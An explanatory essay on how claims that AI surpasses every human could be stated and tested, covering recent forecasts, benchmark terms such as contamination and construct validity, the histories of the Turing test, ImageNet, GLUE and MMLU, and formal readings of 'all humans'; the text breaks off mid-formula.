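# Testing whether AI outperforms every human: how the comparison is defined, measured and audited, and why benchmarks saturate

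## The claim and the vocabulary of testing

Since 2024, the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have forecast that AI will soon be smarter than any human, and a few years later smarter than all humans together. To test such a forecast, somebody has to decide which tasks count, give the same tasks to machines and people, and compare the results. For years researchers tracked AI's progress with chess games and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and today they also give it school and professional exams. The forecasts are broader than any of these tests because they usually don't specify a task.

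### The forecasts

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, gave the best-known version of the claim at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and "no later than next year". By 2030 or 2031, he said, it would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively. Euronews (2026) reported the talk on 22 January and shortened the first prediction to an unqualified one for the end of 2026. A fair test of that prediction would use Musk's later date, the end of 2027.

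Musk had made a similar forecast in April 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). He gave a second deadline in the same interview, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with human-level ability across many tasks, as AI "smarter than the smartest human", and expected it "next year, within two years". The collective half of his forecast was about the amount of computation, rather than intelligence as at Davos. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his full prediction that within five years the total "sentient compute" of AI would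 exceed that of all humans.

After Davos the comparison kept changing:

- In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that within five years AI would do any task better than a human, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей*.
- On 31 August he wrote on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and left out work that requires "shaping atoms". The Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) lists coding, research, writing, legal work and design among the tasks this covers.
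- In September he spoke of all fields, by the end of 2027 or 2028, as Mehta reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026).
- On 22 November he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post that Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes. He named no model and offered no evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out.
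- In a later post he was back in the future tense: superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields", according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, sees Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 as the same prediction with a later date. But the claim changed too. The August version is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. It is also harder, because "anything digital" is false if a good human still wins at even one digital task, whereas a system could be smarter than a person overall and still lose to that person at many tasks. Marcus counts the 2024 forecast as wrong. He notes that AI systems still make things up and that, by his count, they have solved approximately none of the ten challenges he set out at the end of 2024.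 He is probably right, but this is his own judgment, since Musk never said what would have counted as success.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a different standard. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models able to "do things that we ourselves cannot do". He said he would start to speak of superintelligence once AI makes scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2026). This standard compares AI with the limits of what people can do and doesn't require a score for any particular person. Altman also said that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, according to Fortune (2025), a claim that, taken literally, compares the model with only one person.

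### Whether "smarter" means anything

For its article *AI's flawed human yardstick*, the news site Axios asked several researchers about the forecast Musk made in April 2024. Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, said that intelligence has no widely accepted definition, "so there is no general test that people use". Kyunghyun Cho of New York University said that intelligence has many dimensions and that an AI system, a person and a fish are each one dot in that space, so it is silly to ask which dot is smarter. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University gave the example of a calculator, which beats people at arithmetic but is much less capable than they are at higher mathematics.

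These objections count more against the word than against the comparison behind it. If a system does better than the best person on some tasks and worse on others, the winner depends on how much weight each task gets, and Cho is right that no fact about intelligence fixes the weights. But a system that did better than everybody on every task would come out ahead under any weighting. That condition is very demanding and needs careful wording, but a tester could in principle show that a system doesn't meet it.

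Michael Littman, then at the US National Science Foundation, told Axios that the best software already matches or exceeds people on many objective measures, and that such measures are most meaningful in constrained settings. For unconstrained settings, Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that the machine would have to be better than humans at dealing with completely new problems, and said that having data from people who solved roughly the same problems "does not count". To apply this criterion, a tester must know what was in the system's training data.

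### A test with ten items

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads railway timetables better than people do. She writes ten questions about a timetable, such as "You reach Ashby station at 9:10. What is the earliest you can be in Corley?" Testers call each question an *item*. She gives one point for each answer that matches her answer key, so a *score* runs from 0 to 10. The ten items and the scoring rule together make up a *benchmark*.

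Fifty adults take the test. Their average score is 7, and the best score is 9. Either number can serve as a *human baseline*, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A model that scores 8 beats the average adult but scores below the best one, so the result depends on which baseline is used. With only ten questions, chance also affects the result. By the binomial formula, a model that answers 80% of such questions correctly in the long run will still get 7 or fewer right on about a third of ten-question tests.

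However, the teacher's key for item 6 mistakenly gives 10:42, while the timetable shows 10:24. Someone who answers everything correctly therefore scores 9, which is the *ceiling*, the highest score the test allows in practice. The best adult already scores 9, so the test cannot measure how much better she might be. Once the best models also score 9, the test cannot distinguish between them either, which testers call saturation.

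To score 10, a model would have to give the wrong time listed in the key, which it is unlikely to get from the timetable. More probably, it was trained on the key. Perhaps the teacher put her test online, and a company later collected the page with the rest of the web as training data. The presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data is called *contamination*. OpenAI acknowledged that portions of two real benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in the training data of GPT-4, its 2023 model, as Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*.

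The teacher can use a *held-out test set*, a set of questions she keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. She writes twenty questions, publishes ten and keeps the other ten private. If the model gets 9 on the published half and 6 on the private half, while people get about 7 on both, the model was probably trained on the published questions. Without the people's scores, she could not rule out that the private questions are harder.

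The result can also change with the *harness*, which is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. The model scores 6 when it is asked each question once. The same model scores 8 when the harness lets it write a small program to search the timetable, runs it five times and keeps the most common answer. Both scores are correct, but the adults had a pencil and one try. If a headline of "8 against 7" leaves out the harness, readers can't tell that the two sides took the test under different conditions.

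### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability in its name. Even a clean score on the ten items doesn't establish it. If the teacher calls her benchmark "Everyday Planning", a model that beats people on it has still only shown that it can read timetables better than they can. In a newsletter that Ananya quotes, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that surpassing humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as surpassing them at that ability.

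The bar exam, which admits people to legal practice, shows why a test's validity can depend on who takes it. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), we can reasonably predict that a student who does well on it will become a competent lawyer, because in people the understanding that produces the right answers carries over to the job. When a language model gets the same marks, we learn only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not whether it can counsel a nervous client or exercise judgment in an ambiguous situation.

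A model's bar score might predict its legal work rather well, so the essay goes too far when it concludes that for AI such an exam measures only performance on the exam itself. The human case doesn't establish that the score predicts a model's work, but a researcher could test this by giving the same client files to models with different bar scores and checking whether the higher-scoring ones do better work. "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduces a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, is more careful about its own test. In a passage that the University of Sydney essay quotes, it says high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not alone suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

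Shortcuts are a common reason for poor validity. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2011, was meant to test common sense. In one of its sentence pairs, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker must get "it" either removed or repaired. The model has to identify whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Ordinary text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model can pick the right word from statistics. In 2021, as Ananya describes, Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned the sentences into nonsense and gave them to RoBERTa, a language model that had in some cases scored above 80% on the original challenge. It still chose the "correct" word at least 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Part of its score therefore came from shortcuts, although the gap between 60% and 80% could reflect something better. RoBERTa is long obsolete, but researchers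 can still use the method of removing the information an ability would need and measuring how much of the score remains.

The same problem came up in November 2026 with a far harder task. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Three days later, Giella (2026) wrote in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that the work had not been checked. But Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had by then run the proof, 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, through several proof-checking programs, which found every step valid.

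The Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof to show that AI had exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. He was generalizing from a test with one item, even if few harder items exist. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued the opposite in reply to Musk's post of 22 November. LeCun said that no AI can yet drive a car without human help in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. He also argues from very few tasks, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about "every field", which a single success cannot establish. Whether driving is a counterexample depends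 on the tasks that the claim covers, and Musk's August forecast had excluded physical work.

### What depends on the answer, and what a test requires

Forecasts, contracts and safety rules all refer to comparisons of this kind. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that Musk's predicted dates were wrong, and got no reply. If Musk had accepted, they would have needed a test to decide who won. Any contract whose terms change once a system reaches "AGI" needs one too. Giella reports that a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would limit the development of superintelligence, and a regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without a way to recognise superintelligence. NDTV notes that there is no universally agreed threshold for either AGI or superintelligence. According to Kommersant, President Trump signed an order in late September 2026 that requires federal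 agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If officials use the word for every AI system, a rule about superintelligence will need to define the term by measured performance.

A test of the claim has to go through the following steps in order.

1. State the claim: which people, which tasks, by what date, and whether the machine competes with individuals or with people working together.
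2. Choose tasks as broad as the claim, and check their construct validity for machines as well as for people.
3. Measure people on those same tasks and record the conditions.
4. Reach the best people. Fifty adults will rarely include the best timetable reader in a country, let alone in the world.
5. Score the system beside the people, with the harness on record.
6. If the claim concerns overall ability, put the results from the different tasks on one scale.
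7. Retire a test once the best systems reach its ceiling, and replace it with a harder one or with one that has no fixed ceiling.
8. Let outsiders audit the result, from the answer keys and possible contamination to the choice of human baseline.

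## Tests that machines passed, from ImageNet to MMLU

Machines have passed the human baseline on most of the well-known tests. None of those baselines came from the world's best performers at the task. Some came from online workers paid a few dollars an hour, and the most famous one came largely from one person.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human, and then guesses which one is. Turing considered the game a very general measure because the interrogator can raise almost any subject. The person serves as the human baseline. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, the machine will win about half its games.

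The first convincing pass of the Turing test came 75 years after Turing proposed it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 five-minute games. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games when it was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and never ends a sentence with a full stop. With only a minimal instruction to seem human, it won 36%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the interrogators were not just guessing.

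Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot explain a win, since the model has to seem more human than a real person to win a game. But the same model lost most of its games without the persona, so style made the difference between failing and passing. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were less common but among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen themselves describe the test as one of humanlikeness, and a machine smarter than any human would have to hide its intelligence to pass. They did not try longer games, expert interrogators or prizes for correct verdicts, any of which might have lowered the model's score.

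### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers held a yearly contest using it. For each photo, a program got five guesses at what it showed, chosen from 1,000 categories. Its error rate was the share of photos for which none of the five matched the official label. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered a deep neural network, and to 6.7% in 2014.

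The human error rate of 5.1% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). One annotator practised on 500 photos and then labelled 1,500 more, at about one a minute, with the category list and 13 sample pictures per category on the screen. This annotator got 5.1% wrong, while Google's GoogLeNet, the winner that year, got 6.8% of the same photos wrong. Another annotator practised on only 100 photos, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. The gap between the two annotators was therefore much larger than the gap between the better one and GoogLeNet. If the organisers had published only the 12.0%, GoogLeNet would have counted as superhuman in 2014.

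The annotators and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of the better annotator's errors were confusions between similar species or breeds (the categories include more than 120 kinds of dog), and another 24% happened because the annotator had forgotten or never noticed that a category existed. GoogLeNet did well on dogs but had trouble with small or thin objects, photos with colour filters, and things shown as toys, statues or sketches. The two annotators also mostly got different photos wrong. Both were wrong on 2.4% of the 204 photos they both labelled, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%, although the pair had ten guesses per photo between them and GoogLeNet had five.

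A vision model first surpassed estimated human performance in 2015, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) reports a 3.6% error rate for Microsoft's network ResNet and suggests that this was probably close to the limit, because many of the remaining errors came from odd choices by the people who labelled the photos.

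Later audits support that suspicion. The organisers had found about 5 wrong labels in 1,500 photos, or 0.3%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of images, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the contest's validation set and found about 12% of the labels incorrect. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. Allowing five guesses hides many of these errors because a wrong label is often similar to the right one, which may partly explain the organisers' low count. Still, a gap of one or two points between a person and a machine means little on a test with that many doubtful labels.

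### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), launched in June 2016, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. The system answers each question by marking a stretch of text in the article. In January 2018 Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba both passed the human score for exact matches. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) gives 82.650 for Microsoft and 82.44 for Alibaba, against 82.304 for people. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* quotes Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, calling it the milestone "where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". People were still ahead on SQuAD's other score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

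The human score of 82.304 came from questions that at least three workers had each answered. The researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others' as the answer key. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of tests of natural language understanding, point out that this probably underestimates people. If one careful reader marks "in 1912" and another marks "1912", the method counts a human error, whereas a system can learn from the training questions how long an answer the workers usually marked. The workers earned $9 an hour and were told to finish five questions in two minutes.

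GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, followed in April 2018. It combined nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. It had no overall human score until May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, published a score of 87.1. They hired online workers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and excluded anyone who got less than 65% of these right. Five of these newly trained workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items, and their majority answer counted as the human answer.

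The best system scored 83.9 when the human score was published. By early July, about six weeks later, a newer system had passed the human score with 88.4 (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019, *SuperGLUE*).

Some of the machines' advantage came from training on more examples. On the task of matching questions from the website Quora, Google's model BERT got 89.3% right and the workers 80.4%, but BERT had trained on 364,000 examples and the workers had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on 1,000 examples, its score fell to 77.8%. They called their human estimate conservative, and an earlier study supports this. In that study, linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on the grammar task, against 66.4 for the workers. Systems that beat the human estimate also did badly on a separate set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular points of logic and grammar. The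 best result on that set was 0.42 on a correlation scale, while people averaged 0.80.

The same group released SuperGLUE in May 2019, keeping GLUE's two hardest tasks and adding six others. The human baseline was 89.8, and a strengthened BERT scored 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be challenging to close. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues note in *Dynabench* (2021) that models had passed humans on the leaderboard by April 2021.

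This human figure has the same weaknesses as GLUE's, and some new ones. On most of the tasks, people answered a sample of 100 items while systems answered the full test set. Workers earned $3.60 an hour on a task about news articles. On another task, where the reader only has to mark candidate answers as true or false, the official human error rate is 18.2%, which Declerck and colleagues think low pay might explain. Their comparison also shows that the best system in 2023 still trailed people on the expert-written diagnostic set and on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where it scored 77.7% against 80.0% for people.

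### MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from anatomy to law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in September 2020 with two figures for human accuracy. Online workers without special knowledge got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing. No group of experts ever took the test, and the expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on 95th-percentile scores in the real exams from which some questions came, and made an educated guess for the other subjects.

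OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper, so a machine had already outscored the online workers when MMLU was published. No model was reported to beat the expert estimate until December 2023, when Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra. For that score, Google had the model write 32 worked answers to each question and used the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With the usual method of five examples and one answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the expert estimate.

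In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question or more than one correct option. In the virology questions they examined, the share was 57%. The overall error rate would put the ceiling for scores at roughly 93 or 94%. With that many errors in the test, Google's lead of 0.2 points over an estimated expert score can't establish whether the model knew more than experts.

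There were other reasons for doubt. Ananya describes an experiment in which reordering the answer options changed the scores of 11 language models, and mentions some evidence that MMLU was in GPT-3.5's training data. Models of that period also lacked skills that any educated person has. OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 86.4% for GPT-4, which could multiply two-digit numbers perfectly but got almost no products of four- and five-digit numbers right.

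### Whether tests wear out faster

The table counts the months from each test's launch to the first known score above its human figure.

| Test | Launch | Human figure | Passed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 1950 | 50% of games | March 2025 | about 900 |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 5.1% error | 2015 | about 60 |
| SQuAD, exact match | June 2016 | 82.304% | January 2018 | about 19 |
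| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | by July 2019 | about 15 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | by April 2021 | at most 23 |
| MMLU, online workers | September 2020 | 34.5% | September 2020 | 0 |
| MMLU, estimated experts | September 2020 | 89.8% | December 2023 | 39 |

Kiela and colleagues write that machines used to take decades to surpass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, and now routinely do it within a few years. The times in the table fit this pattern up to 2018 but show no clear trend after that. For MMLU, the time is either zero or 39 months, depending on which group of people the machines are compared with.

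The choice of benchmarks explains part of the trend. Kiela and colleagues plotted popular benchmarks, and a list of tests that machines have passed leaves out the ones they haven't. In Declerck and colleagues' 2023 survey, the best system scored 54.2% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions from 2019, while people scored 87%. MathQA had by then gone unpassed for longer than GLUE or SuperGLUE had. Designers also influence how long a test lasts. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues dropped proposed tasks that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without a lot of training. The remaining tasks were by design a little too hard for the systems of the day but manageable for a beginner.

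Results from a broader sample are more mixed. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only about half had results from three or more dates. Among the curves of record scores with enough data to plot, 460 rose steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. They too conclude that many benchmarks saturate quickly, especially recent ones. But a flat curve can also mean that researchers lost interest, and the database held only about a third of all record results. It also doesn't track human scores, so it can't be used to measure how long they stood before machines beat them.

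Machines took between one and two years to match the human scores on popular language tests from 2016 to 2019, which came from briefly trained online workers. This evidence does not show that every new test is passed faster than the last. Test designers who want a comparison to last longer could start by recruiting people who perform better on the test.

### Shortcuts

A system can also exceed a human score through *shortcut learning*, or relying on incidental patterns like those that helped RoBERTa with the Winograd sentences. Shortcuts matter for comparisons with people because a person who sees 20 practice items before the test has no chance to learn these patterns.

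Systems had already passed people on SQuAD when researchers asked online workers to write new questions, in the same format and about the same Wikipedia passages, while a model tried to answer them. A question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer differed enough from the worker's. Kiela and colleagues report that machines were still far behind people on these questions. They describe a similar result for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where models that scored over 90% on two older datasets could not get above 50% on the harder rounds of a new one.

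This method is unfair to the machines, though, because the workers looked for questions that a model would get wrong. People would also score badly on questions chosen because certain people had failed them. Selecting items that models fail also collects faulty ones, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection built from photos that models misclassify, carry a wrong label. Kiela and colleagues had other people verify the questions that fooled a model, which should remove many of the errors but not the selection bias.

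Erik Arakelyan and colleagues altered the items much more lightly, in an experiment that Ananya describes. They took six language models with high scores on language understanding and kept only the sentence pairs for which each model had correctly judged how the two sentences were related, such as whether one implied or contradicted the other. Each model therefore had a perfect score on those pairs, above any human baseline. Another model then reworded one sentence of each pair, changing "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face", for example, and human evaluators confirmed that the meaning was the same. On sentences from datasets they had not trained on, the six models changed up to 58% of their answers, sometimes from "implies" to "contradicts".

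Some of that drop is regression to the mean, because the perfect starting score included lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among the three options would change two-thirds of its answers the second time, so the worst result is not far from guessing. Ananya gives no figure for people on the same rewordings. They would sometimes change an answer, but it's hard to believe they would change half.

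### The goalpost dispute

When a machine passes a test, people often say that the test didn't measure intelligence after all. To many others, this looks like cheating. In a Scientific American article, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence, and that people change the standard whenever AI improves. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has similarly charged that once a machine can do something that seemed uniquely human, we downgrade it to a mechanical skill. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test received little news coverage.

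The usual reply is that the tests were poor proxies. Kiela and colleagues argue that benchmark data contain unintended biases, which make the tasks artificially easy and worse at measuring the intended abilities.

One way to judge between the two sides is to check when each objection first appeared. Philosophers were already arguing in 1964 that human judges are too easy to fool for the Turing test to work. Nangia and Bowman put "conservative" in their paper's subtitle while people were still ahead on GLUE. These critics didn't change the standard after machines met it, since they had said in advance that a pass would prove less than it seemed to. Declerck and colleagues objected that SuperGLUE's human figure was unreliable, but only two years after machines had passed it. Their objection is more open to the charge of changing the standard, although the pay rates and sample sizes they list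 are facts whatever the date.

The accusation is fairer when it concerns predictions. GLUE's creators described solving it as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", and systems passed the human score about 15 months later. Wang and colleagues attribute those gains largely to bigger models, more computing power and more data, along with better use of context. People who expected such tests to remain unsolved much longer were wrong about both the machines and the tests, and they should probably admit both mistakes.

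The dispute now has financial consequences. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Unless the panel names its tests and its human baseline before OpenAI makes that declaration, whichever side loses can say that the criteria were changed.

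## Writing the claim so that it can be tested

In March 2026, a podcast interviewer asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." He also put the odds that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero, as Kahn reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). Both statements could be true, since they concern different tasks. Kahn also notes that people disagree about whom AGI should match, whether it should be the average person, the people with the highest IQs, or the best expert in each field. "Smarter than all humans" leaves a similar choice open, and a tester has to make it before giving anybody a task.

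### Three readings of "all humans"

Let p(h, t) be the score of person h on task t, and s(t) the system's score on the same task. The symbol ∀ means "for every".

In the *best-at-each-task comparison*, the system has to beat every person at every task:

∀t ∀h: s(t) > p(h, t)

A system that beats the best person at a task also beats everyone else at it, so the tester needs only one opponent per task, usually a different person for each task.

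In the *single-person comparison*, every person has one overall score, such as an average, and the system's overall score has to be higher than anybody's:

∀h: average of s(t) over all tasks > average of p(h, t) over all tasks

In the *collective comparison*, people may work together. Let G be any group, from one person up to all of humanity, and let p(G, t) be the group's score on task t:

∀t ∀G: s(t) > p(G, t)

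A system that passes the collective comparison also passes the best-at-each-task comparison, because a group can have a single member. A system that beats everyone at every task also has the highest average, so it passes the single-person comparison. Passing a weaker comparison does not imply passing a stronger one, as a small example shows.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
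| Ruth | 95 | 40 | 50 | 61.7 |
| Omar | 40 | 95 | 50 | 61.7 |
| Lena | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63.3 |
| System | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85.0 |

The system's average is more than 21 points above that of Lena, the best of the three. It also beats each person at two of the three tasks, but it loses task 1 to Ruth, task 2 to Omar and task 3 to Lena. "The system outperforms all three people" is therefore true as a single-person comparison and false as a best-at-each-task comparison, so people who agree on every score could still disagree about the claim. The system also fails the collective comparison, because the three people could give each task to their specialist and score 95, 95 and 90.

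The single-person result depends on how much each task counts. If tasks 2 and 3 count equally, Ruth overtakes the system only when task 1 makes up more than 80% of the total, so the result here would hold under most weightings. Adding a task can change it much more easily. Suppose task 4 is folding a shirt, and all three people score 70 while the system, which has no hands, scores 0. The system's average drops to 63.75, below Lena's, which rises to 65.

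### What else the claim has to fix

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) says that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A tester has to expand these into a longer list.

A testable claim first specifies the tasks, or a rule for generating them, and whether physical work counts. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, excludes physical tasks from its requirements because machines' physical abilities lag behind their others. It does require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

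The time allowed can reverse a result. A system that answers in a minute may beat an expert who has an hour but lose to the same expert given a week. Cost matters too, because an employer would still hire the expert if the system needed a million dollars of computing to win. The number of attempts also matters, as it did in the timetable test.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and systems work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and the same access to external tools. Deciding whether the people may use AI is harder. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. We would learn little from comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because real drivers have them. But if people may use the system under test, they can usually match it by copying its answer, and the claim that it outperforms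 every human becomes almost impossible to satisfy.

The claim also needs a margin. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no system can reliably beat a competent adult at it, and the formula for the best-at-each-task comparison fails for this game. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) avoids this problem by defining a machine as "superhuman" if it outperforms its human opponent in at least one game, is never worse in any, and experts judge its play to be no worse than average. Where ties are not the problem, the tester should decide in advance how large a lead counts as a win, because anyone who can set the margin after seeing the scores can often pick the winner. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI systems, includes a threshold that auditors must publish before the audit period begins.

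The last item is the date at which the people are measured. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, that humans get better as their tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues allow people only the technology of 2010.

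### Why one loss refutes the claim and no number of wins proves it

The claim that the system is best at each task is false if one person is reliably better at any one of them. In the example, Ruth's 95 on task 1 is enough to refute it, whatever the scores on the other two tasks. The person has to be reliably better because a system can lose once through bad luck or a faulty answer key.

The single-person claim is harder to refute, because it requires one person with a better overall score than the system. A thousand specialists who each beat the system only in their own field don't refute it. Critics often overlook this when they answer a forecast by naming something AI still can't do. LeCun's example is driving, but a system that can't drive could still have a higher overall score than anyone alive.

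The claim that an AI system beats the best person at each task can in principle be proved if the list of tasks is short and fixed, but "every task" has no complete list. Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random from a large pool, and the system beats the best person at all of them. The tester can then be 95% confident that the system would lose at fewer than 1% of the tasks in the pool. If the pool contains 100,000 tasks, the system could still lose at nearly a thousand of them, and the calculation doesn't cover tasks outside the pool.

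Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare testing intelligence with testing whether a sequence of numbers is random. A random sequence has no significant pattern of any kind, but statisticians can check only for the patterns they think of, so a sequence that passes every check may still have a pattern they missed. Legg and Hutter argue against redefining "random" as "passes these checks", because somebody could then construct a sequence that has a pattern but passes them all. Developers could likewise train a system for a published list of tasks, which is a good reason not to define "smarter than everyone" by such a list.

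Morris and colleagues propose a practical substitute for proof, a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system passes most of it, including the new tasks, they would assume that its remaining failures are too specialised or unusual to matter. This is a sensible way to decide whether a system is generally useful, but it works less well for a claim that a system outperforms every human, because the best humans are specialists, who are most likely to win at specialised tasks.

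Many forecasters and researchers qualify their claims with "most tasks" or "practically every field". A single counterexample can't refute such a claim, so testing it requires counting the tasks the AI wins and loses. The result depends on how the tasks are divided. If a system loses at algebra, geometry and statistics but wins at seven other subjects, it wins at 70% of subjects, or at 87.5% if the three it loses are counted together as mathematics.

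Some standards have the opposite asymmetry, in that one success would establish the claim but no number of failures could refute it, since the next attempt might succeed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can", and Altman's standard of discoveries that humans cannot make on their own is similar. But a success is hard to recognise. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which doesn't show that they couldn't have proved it. One of them also worked on the proof with Claude.

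### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In their definition, an agent (a person, an animal or a program) acts in an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. A chess game is one such environment, with a reward for winning. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

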